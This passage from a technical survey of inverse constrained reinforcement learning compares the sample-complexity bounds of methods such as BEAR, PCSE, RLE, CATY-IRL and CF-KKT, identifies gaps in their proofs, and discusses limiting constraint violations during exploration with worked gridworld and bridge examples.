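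The linear programme for the 49-state grid from earlier has 392 unknowns, 49 flow equations and two filters, which a standard solver handles easily. The convex problem in the full version of AceIRL is harder, and Lindner and colleagues wanted future work to find an efficient algorithm that avoids convex optimisation. A linear programme doesn't meet that goal, because it is still convex optimisation, though of the simplest kind.

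### Solving it with two step sizes

Yue, Li and Liu solve the programme by gradient steps. They attach a price $\lambda_1\ge0$ to exceeding the cost limit and a price $\lambda_2\ge0$ to missing the reward target, and combine everything into one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\rho,\lambda)=-\sum\rho\,C+\lambda_1\Big(\sum\rho\,\hat c_k-\text{cost limit}\Big)+\lambda_2\Big(\text{reward target}-\sum\rho\,r\Big).$$

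The learner updates $\rho$ to decrease $L$ and the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to increase it. The update to $\rho$ favours state-action pairs with larger values of $C-\lambda_1\hat c_k+\lambda_2 r$. If both multipliers are zero, only the error bound $C$ remains, and PCSE explores like BEAR. If the policy uses the shortcut too much, $\lambda_1$ rises until the update no longer favours it.

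The two updates use different step sizes, which is why the method is called two-timescale stochastic approximation. The preprint suggests steps proportional to $1/t$ for $\rho$ and to $1/t^{0.5+\kappa}$ for the prices, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 0.5. If $\kappa=0.25$, the price steps are ten times as large as the policy steps after 10,000 updates. Both step sizes shrink quickly enough for random noise to average out, but slowly enough for the search to travel as far as it needs to. Yue, Li and Liu also assume Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies both filters by some margin.

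The preprint states that the method converges in the limit, but the step sizes seem to be the wrong way round. The standard convergence argument requires the faster quantity to settle while the slower one stays fixed. If the policy stays fixed at 30% on the shortcut when the limit is 20%, the price $\lambda_1$ rises forever. But with fixed prices, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that has a solution, so the policy should take the faster steps. Each step must also return $\rho$ to the set of valid occupancy measures, which the preprint's update doesn't do. In a small environment, a linear programming solver avoids both problems.

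### The theorem and when it promises a gain

PCSE's theorem takes the smaller of two bounds. If the algorithm stops after round $K$, the preprint's claim is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it meets the two-sided criterion after

$$n\le\tilde O\!\left(\min\left\{\frac{\check\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon_K^2},\;\frac{\sigma^2(6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b)^2SA}{\min_{s,a}\big(A_c^*(s,a)\big)^2\,\varepsilon_K^2}\right\}\right)$$

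samples. The first bound is BEAR's. In the second, $\varepsilon_{K-1}$ is the accuracy one round before the end, and $A_c^*(s,a)$ is the cost advantage: how much more an action costs in total than the cheapest action in that state, if the agent keeps costs as low as possible afterwards. The calculation uses the true feasible cost function closest to the learner's own.

The two sigmas are usually equal, so the second bound is smaller when the smallest cost advantage exceeds $(1-\gamma)(6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b)$. The table compares the factors that differ.

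| γ | Budget | $\varepsilon_{K-1}$ | Smallest cost advantage | BEAR's factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 121 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 900 |

A cost advantage of 1 gives an elevenfold gain, while an advantage of 0.1 gives none unless the learner is already fairly accurate or has to look far ahead. A positive budget limits the gain because the term $b$ doesn't change as the learner becomes more accurate. Yue, Li and Liu add that long rounds hurt, as they do with AceIRL.

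Both bounds still contain σ, which includes a division by the smallest reward advantage. In the 49-state grid with a target of 0.5, an elevenfold improvement would lower BEAR's bound from about $2.5\times10^{14}$ samples to about $2\times10^{13}$.

### Actions with no cost advantage

As in AceIRL's bound, the minimum is zero if read literally, here because the lowest-cost action in each state has zero cost advantage. The theorem would then give no improvement over BEAR's bound. The minimum therefore has to exclude actions with zero advantage, but the proof does not work with that reading.

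The proof assumes that by round $K$ every pair satisfies

$$C_K(s,a)\le A_c^*(s,a)\,\frac{\varepsilon_K}{6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b}.$$

A policy's cost above the minimum is the discounted total of the cost advantages of its actions. The cost filter keeps this total below $6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b$. The filter's margin contributes $4\varepsilon_{K-1}$, and switching between the estimated cost function and the nearby true one contributes the other $2\varepsilon_{K-1}$. Summing the inequality along a candidate's path then shows that the candidate's error bounds total at most $\varepsilon_K$.

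However, for an action with zero advantage, the inequality requires an error bound of zero, which no finite number of visits can achieve. Leaving those actions out doesn't help, because then nothing limits their errors, and a policy with the lowest possible cost takes only actions with zero advantage.

One fix is to split the allowed error in half, apply a requirement like BEAR's to actions with zero advantage, and apply the easier requirement only to the others. Under a hard constraint, this saves very few visits. If the agent can always avoid future costs, an action's cost advantage is just its own cost, which is zero for every permitted action. In a 49-state grid with reliable moves and one forbidden cell in the middle, only the 8 moves into that cell have a positive advantage, so the other 384 state-action pairs would need as many visits as before.

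PCSE is meant to save samples by skipping actions with low reward, but the proof of the second bound never uses the reward filter. A useful theorem would probably have to include the gap in reward, as AceIRL's bound does. This gap is 0.154 for the slow path.

The proof of the first bound has its own gap. Yue, Li and Liu argue that BEAR's result also holds for PCSE because PCSE's stopping test is easier to pass. That would follow if PCSE collected the same data as BEAR, but it is designed to collect different data. The proof also repeats a mistake from BEAR's analysis about states that are hard to reach.

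Finally, the proof leaves out the error in the cost of the first action, though the criterion counts it for every pair. Suppose the learner drops the shortcut while the error bound on its cost is still 0.3 and the target is 0.1. PCSE rarely returns to the shortcut, so it may stop with that bound almost unchanged. This does no harm under a hard constraint if the learner is right that the shortcut has a positive cost. Under a soft constraint, the size of the cost determines how often an agent may use the shortcut, and an error of 0.3 could put the agent over budget.

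## Deciding whether to explore: comparison with demonstrations alone

BEAR and PCSE both need an environment to explore and an expert who answers questions. Many engineers have only a record of what the expert did. How much they lose depends mainly on whether they already know the environment's dynamics.

### When the learner knows the dynamics

If the learner in the two-plank bridge example knows that both planks hold, it can calculate that, from the foot of the bridge, crossing is worth 0.81 and the detour 0.59, without having seen anyone cross. It can then infer from a single recorded walk along the detour that crossing must carry a cost. Scobee and Sastry's method, which assumes known dynamics, works in this situation.

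Locating the cost is harder, because the recorded walk is consistent with a cost on either plank. If the constraint is hard, asking the expert what to do on the first plank would show where the cost is. If the expert would walk on, the second plank must have no cost, so the cost is on the first. If the expert would turn back, the minimal explanation puts the cost on the second plank, because walking on is worth 0.9 and turning back only $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. The location matters if an agent later has a reason to stand on the first plank, for example to pick something up.

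### When the learner does not know the dynamics

Now suppose the bridge is rickety, and the learner doesn't know the probability $p$ that it holds. The detour is evidence of a rule only if $p$ is above about 0.729. The learner has a recording of other people's walks, and 1 in 100 of those walks crosses the bridge.

With 100 recorded walks, there is a 37% chance that none of them crosses. It takes 298 walks to have a 95% chance of at least one crossing. If the true $p$ is 0.75, the learner needs roughly 1,700 crossings, as calculated earlier, which takes about 170,000 recorded walks. A learner that could choose to walk to the bridge would need only about 1,700 walks.

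If the probability of a recorded crossing is 0 instead of 0.01, no amount of data is enough to tell whether the bridge holds. The recorded data would be the same if the bridge always held or always collapsed, but the detour suggests a rule against crossing only if the bridge holds.

Under a hard constraint, the expert avoids forbidden states, so its demonstrations don't show what it would do in them. Noise can help a little. In the gridworlds that Yue and colleagues used, 5% of moves are random, so an expert sometimes lands in a state it would have avoided, and a recording would then include what it does there.

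### What fixed data can identify

The theory of learning from fixed data concerns rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* starts by relaxing the definition of the feasible reward set. Earlier work required a reward to make the expert optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* requires only that the expert earn the maximum return from the start, so the expert's policy in unreached states no longer matters.

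Even this set is not learnable from incomplete data. To decide whether a reward belongs to it, the learner has to compare the expert with every alternative, and for that it needs to know where every action leads. If the data miss a state-action pair, many transition models fit them equally well. The paper therefore replaces the feasible set with two others:

- a subset, containing the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that fits the data;
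- a superset, containing the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

These are the tightest learnable sets on either side of the true one, and all three coincide if the data cover every pair.

The paper does not treat constraints, but the same construction can be applied to the rickety bridge. If nobody has ever crossed, $p$ could be anything. If $p$ is above 0.729, the bridge must have a positive cost, and if it is below, the minimal explanation requires a cost of zero. No cost satisfies both conditions, so the subset is empty. The superset contains every possible cost, so we learn nothing about the bridge from the data.

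If the explanation doesn't have to be minimal, the subset is non-empty. Any positive cost on the bridge makes the expert optimal whatever $p$ is, so the learner can be sure that forbidding the bridge explains the detour. But the same reasoning applies to every untried action that might lead somewhere better. The learner ends up forbidding nearly everything the expert didn't do, and an agent that obeys this constraint can only copy the expert.

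*Offline Inverse RL* contains a similar negative result for rewards. If the learner has only the demonstrations of a deterministic expert, every reward function in the subset gives the expert's action at least as much reward as any other action in the same state. The subset excludes reward functions that give more reward to another action with bad consequences, because the learner doesn't know those consequences. It does contain such reward functions if the learner knows where the other action leads and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

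The paper's simpler algorithm, IRLO, uses two datasets, one from the expert and one from some other policy that also takes the expert's actions with positive probability. For episodes of $H$ steps, the number of trajectories it needs from the other policy is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3 Z\log\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big)+\frac{\log\frac1\delta}{\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_{\min}}}\right).$$

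Here $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that this policy can reach, $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which it visits a combination. The last term is the number of trajectories needed to see every reachable combination. With $\rho_{\min}=0.01$ and δ = 0.05, it is about 298, the same as for the bridge. The number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on ε, since these trajectories only need to cover the states the expert visits.

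The bound stays finite even when the data miss the bridge completely, only because the target is now the best subset and superset that the data allow. The learner finds these quickly, but they may be far apart.

A second algorithm, PIRLO, adds a safety margin so that, with high probability, the estimated subset lies inside the true set and the estimated superset contains it. The drawback is an additional term that grows with $H^6$. PIRLO can sort proposed rewards into those that explain the expert, those that don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. *Offline Inverse RL* uses it to do this with highway driving data. An engineer with a list of candidate constraints could use a tool like this to sort them, and to see from the unclassified ones where to collect more data.

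### How much coverage the data need

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* instead handles incomplete data with an offline algorithm, RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism), which estimates the transitions and the expert's policy, computes rewards from them, and subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data. With high probability, the estimated rewards are never higher than the true ones, so an agent that plans with them won't choose a poorly known action because its reward was overestimated.

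The guarantee measures the error along one chosen policy, and the data have to cover that policy. Writing $d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)$ for the probability that this policy visits a pair at step $h$ and $d_h^{b}(s,a)$ for the corresponding probability in the data, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{b}(s,a)}\le C^*.$$

For the full set of rewards, RLP needs about $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when ε is small. The paper also proves that no algorithm can always succeed with fewer than about $H^2SC^*\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

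Suppose the chosen policy always crosses the bridge and 1% of the recorded walks do. The ratio is then 100 at every step along the crossing, and $SC^*$ is 100. If every recorded walk crossed, $SC^*$ would be 1. The bound is thus 100 times larger when only 1% cross, which matches the simple count of crossings. If no recorded walk crosses, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

If the data are the expert's own trajectories and the learner also measures the error along the expert's policy, the bound improves to about $H^3S^2/\varepsilon^2$. This guarantee is useful for learning a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well. The equivalent guarantee would not help with learning a hard constraint, because the expert's path has zero cost. A learner could achieve zero error along that path by assigning zero cost to everything the expert did, without learning anything about what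 is forbidden.

A pessimistic approach to constraints would add a penalty to the estimated cost wherever data are scarce. The agent would then avoid unfamiliar actions, as it would with the non-minimal subset. This may be enough if the agent will do the same task in the same environment, but it is a poor result if the constraint is meant for a new task, where the expert's old route may not exist or may no longer be the best legal one.

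### What exploration adds

RLE (Reward Learning with Exploration), from the same paper, is the online counterpart of RLP. The learner first explores, ignoring any reward, to find a policy that reaches every part of the environment about as well as possible. It then collects data with that policy, asking the expert in every state it visits, and runs RLP on a subsample.

For small ε, RLE needs about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This bound has the number of actions $A$ where the offline bound has the coverage coefficient $C^*$, because the exploratory policy covers every other policy to within a factor of roughly $A$. The guarantee also holds for all policies at once, rather than only for the chosen policy as in the offline case.

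These two bounds give a rough idea of when exploration needs fewer samples. A 49-state grid with 8 actions has $SA=392$. A recording in which 1% of walks cross the bridge has $SC^*=100$, so the offline bound for the crossing policy is lower. Exploration has the lower bound only if fewer than 1 in 392 recorded walks cross, or about 0.26%. These are upper bounds, so the actual requirements may compare differently, but an engineer who already has a large and varied recording shouldn't assume that exploration would need fewer samples.

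RLE's theorem also applies only if ε is below $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. For the grid with 10-step episodes, that is about $3\times10^{-25}$, which no experiment will reach. At ordinary accuracies, the exploration stage may account for most of the samples. The theorem describes how the sample requirement grows and is unsuitable for planning an experiment.

The corresponding lower bound is about $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For the same grid, it is 61 times smaller than the upper bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also recalculates the result of Lindner and colleagues to cover the whole set of rewards, and gets the same order as for RLE.

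Better exploration can't avoid most of this cost. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved the first minimax lower bound for estimating the feasible set with a generative model. A minimax lower bound is a number of samples that every algorithm needs on at least one problem of a given size. Theirs is of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big),$$

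and simply sampling every pair equally often achieves it, apart from logarithms. So even a learner with a perfect simulator needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of states.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives an earlier, weaker lower bound for learners that estimate the transitions from observed trajectories. The number of samples must grow at least as fast as $n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of states. These learners look for a single reward function that generates the expert's policy, so the two results don't conflict.

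### Large state spaces

The number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows with the number of states $S$, which makes estimating it impractical for most real tasks. A camera image or a robot's joint angles can take far more values than a learner could visit. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, for instance, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear combinations of $d$ known features, so the number of samples depends on $d$ instead of $S$.

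*Reward Compatibility* proves that this assumption does not help in learning the feasible set, because it restricts the environment and the reward but not the expert's policy. The proof uses a task with one step, $S$ states and two actions. The first action has the same reward θ in every state, where θ is between −1 and 1, and the second action has zero reward. If the expert always takes the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, θ can only be 0. A learner that has not asked about every state can't rule out a single exception, so it needs at least $S$ expert queries.

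The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, solves an easier problem than describing the whole feasible set. It takes one proposed reward, estimates how much return the expert loses compared with the best policy for that reward, and classifies the reward as compatible if the loss is small enough. The feasible set excludes a reward that values the expert's choice at 0.99 and the best choice at 1, just as it excludes one that values the expert's choice at 0. CATY-IRL estimates a much smaller loss for the first reward than for the second, and its estimate barely changes if the expert's choice is suboptimal in a single state out of a million.

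With reward-free exploration, CATY-IRL needs about $H^3SA\,(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to learn the transitions of a small environment. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, which introduced the algorithm, proves that no method can do better in this case, apart from logarithmic factors. In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL needs $H^5d\,(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, whatever the number of states. An offline version, CATY-OFF-IRL, works only for small state spaces, and its bound is inversely proportional to the smallest visit probability in the data.

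A similar test for constraints would take a proposed cost function, find the best policy within the budget, and calculate how much more reward that policy earns than the expert. A large difference would mean that the proposed constraint is too weak to explain the expert's behavior. The test would also need a second part, because a constraint that forbids everything except the expert's route would pass with a difference of zero.

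### Which results carry over to constraints

The basic limitation of fixed data also applies here, as the bridge showed, and so does the need to ask about nearly every state. Suppose there are $S$ rooms, each with a fast exit worth 1 and a slow exit worth 0, under a hard constraint with a maximum cost of 1. If the expert uses the fast exit everywhere, all costs are zero. If it uses the slow exit in one room, the fast exit there must have a cost, possibly as high as 1. A learner that skips that room gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one of them. To keep its failure probability below δ in both, it can skip any room with probability at most $2\delta$. With δ = 0.05 and ε below 0.5, it needs at least $0.9S$ expert answers on average. Recorded demonstrations would have to cover the rooms just as thoroughly.

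The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the lower bounds for rewards does not carry over to hard constraints. A reward estimate can always become more precise, but the feasible cost set is exact once the learner knows the sign of every reward advantage. The difficulty therefore depends on how close the advantages are to zero. Halving the margin by which $p$ exceeds 0.729 would roughly quadruple the number of crossings needed, whatever accuracy the user asked for.

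Nobody has shown that the upper bounds for RLP, RLE or CATY-IRL hold for learning constraints. RLE's exploration stage would suit constraint learning because it depends on neither the reward nor the cost. It might also offer a way to repair BEAR's theorem, whose proof fails for states that are hard to reach. Someone would still have to work out how errors in the reward advantage affect the result.

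No lower bound specific to ICRL appears to have been published. Yue and colleagues left deriving one to future work in their preprint, and the abstract of the published version doesn't mention one. Without a lower bound, we can't tell how much of BEAR's large bound reflects the difficulty of the problem and how much comes from the method of proof.

### The cost of acting once the constraint is known

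An agent that already knows its constraint still has to learn how to act under it. The number of samples this takes is a useful baseline for the number needed to infer the constraint. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) proved sample complexity bounds for a learner that knows the reward and cost functions but has to learn the transitions by exploring.

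If the final policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This matches the lower bound for unconstrained reinforcement learning, so the constraint adds essentially no difficulty. If the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, the algorithm needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where ζ is the difference between the budget and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. The learner then has to aim below the budget to allow for its own errors, which is harder when ζ is small.

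Under a hard constraint, the budget and ζ are both zero, so the second bound is infinite. But if the agent knows which pairs are forbidden and every state it can reach still has a permitted action, it can delete the forbidden pairs and solve an ordinary problem.

The table compares these bounds with those for inference. It leaves out constants, logarithms, the dependence on δ and terms that matter only when ε is large. The bounds count episodes, except those for uniform sampling, BEAR and PCSE, which count single samples.

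| Method | Access to the environment | Access to the expert | What it identifies | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling (rewards) | Generative model | Queries in any state | Feasible reward set | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| RLE | Own exploration | An answer in every visited state | Feasible reward set | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ |
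| CATY-IRL | Own exploration | Demonstrations | Whether a given reward is compatible | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| RLP | Fixed data | An answer in every recorded state | Rewards, accurate along a policy the data cover | $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SC^*\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| IRLO | Fixed data | Demonstrations | A subset and a superset of the feasible rewards | $H^3ZS_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ | Open |
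| BEAR | Own exploration | An answer in every visited state | Feasible cost set | $\check\sigma^2SA/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, with a gap in the proof | None published |
| PCSE | Own exploration | An answer in every visited state | Feasible cost set | BEAR's bound or a second one, whichever is smaller, with gaps in both proofs | None published |
| Acting under a known constraint, small violations allowed | Own exploration | None | A near-optimal policy | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
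| Acting under a known constraint, no violations | Own exploration | None | A near-optimal policy | $H^5SA/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$, with a generative model |

For the 49-state grid with 8 actions, 10-step episodes and ε = 1, the formula for acting with small violations gives about 390,000 episodes. Recovering the feasible reward set with RLE takes 490 times as many episodes. BEAR's formula, with γ = 0.9 and the earlier value of σ, gives about $5\times10^{11}$ samples, more than 100,000 times as many samples as acting. These formulas are worst-case and omit constants, so the ratios indicate only that inference has much weaker guarantees than acting.

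The data needed to infer the constraint also overlaps with the data needed to plan. A learner that has explored thoroughly enough to infer the constraint has a good model of the transitions and can plan in it without collecting more data. If the agent has to learn the environment anyway, inferring the constraint takes less additional exploration. A learner with demonstrations alone has no such model outside the expert's path.

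### Counting the expert's answers

BEAR and PCSE have two advantages over a learner that has only demonstrations. They choose where to go, and they receive an expert action in every state they visit. Comparing them with such a learner measures the combined effect of both advantages. The rickety bridge shows what each contributes.

A learner that explores but can't question the expert finds out how often each plank holds, which puts it in the same position as a learner that knew the dynamics from the start. It can infer that crossing carries a penalty, but not which plank the penalty is on. A learner that can question the expert but can't explore might find out that the expert would turn back on the first plank, but not whether this is because of a rule or because the second plank is rotten. A learner needs both abilities to identify the cause and the plank it is on.

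A fair comparison would therefore test exploration and expert queries separately. In their preprint, Yue and colleagues compared BEAR and PCSE with four other exploration rules, but not with a learner restricted to demonstrations. Their results can show which of these rules works best, but not how much exploration improves on demonstrations alone.

A simulator can run millions of steps overnight, while a human expert might answer only a few hundred questions. BEAR asks the expert one question per step, so its bound on samples is also its bound on questions. If the expert is deterministic, almost all of these questions are redundant. In the 49-state grid, the learner could store 49 answers and never ask again. Theoretical work on learning rewards already counts simulator steps and expert questions separately, and work on learning constraints should too.

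### Using structure instead of exploration

The theory above treats every state-action pair as a separate unknown, so a learner can't use data about one pair to learn about its neighbours. In physical systems, though, neighbouring pairs usually have similar outcomes. If a robot's motor gets slightly more power, the robot will move slightly further, and a model trained on nearby data can predict by how much. With enough structure of this kind, a learner can infer a constraint from very little data without exploring.

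In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learned a constraint from a single expert trajectory. They assumed that the reward is known and differentiable, and that the constraint is known except for one number, θ. For two of their robots, the constraint is that the robot's position $x$ must be at least θ.

The method first fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's recorded transitions. It then uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a constrained optimum. If a small change in the expert's actions would increase the total reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. For example, a robot that receives more reward the further left it goes, but stops at −3, is at an optimum only if something prevents it from going past −3. The method searches for the θ that brings the recorded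 trajectory closest to satisfying these conditions. The search is a mixed-integer programme because it must also determine whether the constraint is active at each time step.

Zhang and colleagues compared the results on two robots with those of ICSDICE, an offline ICRL method from 2024. ICSDICE learns from expert data and data from policies that may have broken the constraint, and looks for higher-reward behaviour that the expert avoids. For this test, they gave ICSDICE the same one-parameter form.

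| System | True θ | Estimate from one expert trajectory | ICSDICE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | Not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | Not tested |
| Half-cheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The two methods have errors of similar size on the ant, but an estimate of −2.05 keeps the robot further from the boundary than necessary, while an estimate of −3.99 lets it go almost a full unit into the forbidden region. Zhang and colleagues attribute their own error to demonstrations that did not satisfy the optimality conditions well.

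A single trajectory is enough here because all but one parameter of the constraint is given in advance. If the true constraint also excluded a region on the right, a trajectory that touched only the left boundary would not reveal that region, and a one-parameter form could not represent it.

For constraints of unknown shape, Zhang and colleagues developed a second method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which represents the constraint with a neural network. The method takes short stretches of the expert's trajectory, adds random noise to the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict what would have happened. If a modified stretch would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated value of its final state, the method trains the network to classify it as forbidden.

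The justification is the same as for a positive reward advantage, namely that an optimal expert would have taken the better stretch if it were legal. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a perfect model of the dynamics and the true value function, but in practice both are estimates. They also simplified the KKT conditions to apply to one transition at a time, because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

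On four two-dimensional mazes, the average overlap between the true and learned forbidden regions was 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, where overlap is the area in both regions divided by the area in either. When a planner used the learned constraints, the share of time steps that broke the true constraint fell on all four mazes, for example from 0.174 to 0.042 on one and from 0.140 to 0.080 on another. On some mazes, even a planner that knew the true constraint broke it a few per cent of the time, because the controller cut across corners.

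They also compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE on five simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE had those plus 200,000 transitions from suboptimal policies. Policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had between 35% and 97% fewer violations. On the ant, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per 1,000, and the return rose from 2,265 to 2,449. On three of the five robots, the safer policies had lower returns.

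These results are good evidence that demonstrations can be enough when the dynamics are smooth and the expert passes close to the constraint. They don't show whether exploration would have done better, since none of the methods used it. They also don't include a bound on the number of samples.

The approach depends on the learned model being right about places the expert did not go, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Near the boundary of a robot's permitted range, the physics is much the same on both sides, so the model has a good chance of being right. At the foot of the rickety bridge, the model would have to predict how the planks behave from data about the path beside the river. CF-KKT would infer a rule against crossing if the model wrongly predicted that the bridge holds, and would miss a real rule if the model wrongly predicted a collapse.

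## Limiting harm while exploring

A learner without a model of its environment can find out where an action leads only by taking it. That action may violate the constraint the learner is trying to infer. The learner receives no signal when it violates a constraint, so it wouldn't notice and would learn only where the action leads.

Under a hard constraint, no exploration strategy can guarantee both zero violations and a correct answer unless the learner has another source of information. As with fixed data, a learner that never steps onto the bridge can't tell a sound bridge with a lion on it from one that always collapses, but stepping onto it breaks the rule if the lion is there. The answer matters mainly if the agent later works somewhere with a sound bridge.

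### How many violations BEAR and PCSE need

BEAR stops when the error bound is small enough for every state-action pair, including the forbidden ones. It therefore has to visit each forbidden pair as often as each permitted one.

In the earlier grid of 49 cells and eight moves, 5% of moves go in a random direction, as in the preprint by Yue and colleagues. If only the central cell is forbidden and every pair of cell and move needs $m$ visits, the learner must try each move $m$ times from each of the eight neighbouring cells. Counting accidental moves, this takes it into the centre $m$ times on average from each neighbour, or about $8m$ times in total. These entries also let it try each move out of the centre $m$ times.

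| Visits per pair | Total samples | Entries into the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,960 | 40 |
| 100 | 39,200 | 800 |
| 3.8 × 10¹⁰ (the preprint's bound, with ε = 1) | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹¹ |

The learner learns nothing about the rule from most of these violations. If the agent travels from one corner to the opposite one and moves are reliable, only one of the eight moves into the centre, the diagonal step from the side nearest the start, earns more than the expert's choice. The other seven count as non-critical and get a cost of zero, however often the learner tries them.

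Even the informative step needs few trials. With γ = 0.9, going through the centre from that neighbouring cell has a value of 0.729, and going around it has a value of 0.656. If a failed step leaves the agent where it was, stepping into the centre is better as long as it succeeds more than 47% of the time. Five successes in a row would be good evidence that it does, since a step with a 47% success rate would succeed five times in a row only about 2% of the time. A learner that already knew the rest of the grid could therefore infer the rule after about five violations.

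PCSE's cost filter gives no protection at the start, when it admits every policy. It also relies on the estimated cost, so it can't limit violations that the learner has not yet recognised. The reward filter is designed to favour high-reward policies, which are most likely to break a constraint. In the earlier example with three routes, PCSE took the forbidden shortcut in 20% of episodes during a round in which BEAR never took it.

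The cost filter tightens as the learner becomes more accurate, but it can allow many violations first. Suppose the shortcut has an estimated cost of 1, and the accuracy $\varepsilon_k$ (lower is more accurate) starts at 2.5, as in the preprint's appendix for γ = 0.9, and falls with the inverse square root of the number of episodes. The filter then allows the shortcut in all of the first 100 episodes and about 1,900 times in the first 10,000.

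Neither sample-complexity theorem limits violations. The experimental costs that Yue and colleagues report measure the safety of the learned policy, not of the exploration that produced it.

### Exploring in a simulator

In a simulator, violations do no harm. The simulator doesn't need to model the danger behind a rule, because the learner infers the rule from the real expert's choices. But it must accurately predict where forbidden actions lead, and engineers are likely to have the least real data about those actions.

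Small errors in the simulator matter when an action's reward advantage is close to zero. If the rickety bridge holds with probability 0.70, just below the threshold of 0.729, but the simulator uses 0.80, the learner infers a rule that doesn't exist. If the true probability is 0.80 and the simulator uses 0.70, the learner misses the lion. Running the simulator for longer doesn't help, because the learner only becomes more certain of the wrong probability.

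A learner with an accurate model of the dynamics can work out which behaviour is forbidden without trying it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used known dynamics to generate trajectories that would have served the demonstrator's goal better than the one they chose. Since the demonstrator did not choose them, these trajectories must be unsafe. An integer program then searches for an unsafe region consistent with both the demonstrated and the generated trajectories.

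### Asking the expert instead of acting

Asking the expert what they would do is harmless, but the answer doesn't reveal the reason, as with the rotten plank. The learner could instead ask where the action leads. Someone who knows the bridge can say whether it is sound, but probably can't tell a 75% chance of holding from a 70% chance.

The learner could also ask the expert whether an action is allowed. In the 49-state grid, 392 yes-or-no answers would determine the whole constraint without any violations. They would also reveal prohibitions on unrewarding actions, which the expert's behaviour can't reveal. Asking works well in small environments if the expert can judge individual cases, but it doesn't scale to large state spaces, and one mistaken "yes" can cause the harm the question was meant to prevent.

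Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that specifying a whole constraint by hand takes time and is prone to error. But judging a single case is easier than stating a general rule, so an engineer could save questions about single cases for the actions that would have the worst consequences.

### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

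Another way to avoid violations is to behave only as safe demonstrators have behaved. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). It uses demonstrations of different tasks with the same constraints. The demonstrations must be safe but don't have to be optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know each demonstrator's reward.

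The method works because a mixture of safe policies is also safe. If one policy has an expected cost of 0.3 and another 0.5, an agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them has an expected cost of 0.4. Its expected cost therefore stays within any budget that both policies meet.

CoCoRL describes each policy by its discounted totals of features, such as speed or leaving the road, and assumes that costs are linear in these features. Any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals is then safe, even if it isn't a mixture of their policies. In a small environment, the features can be the visits to each state-action pair, so this assumption doesn't restrict the costs.

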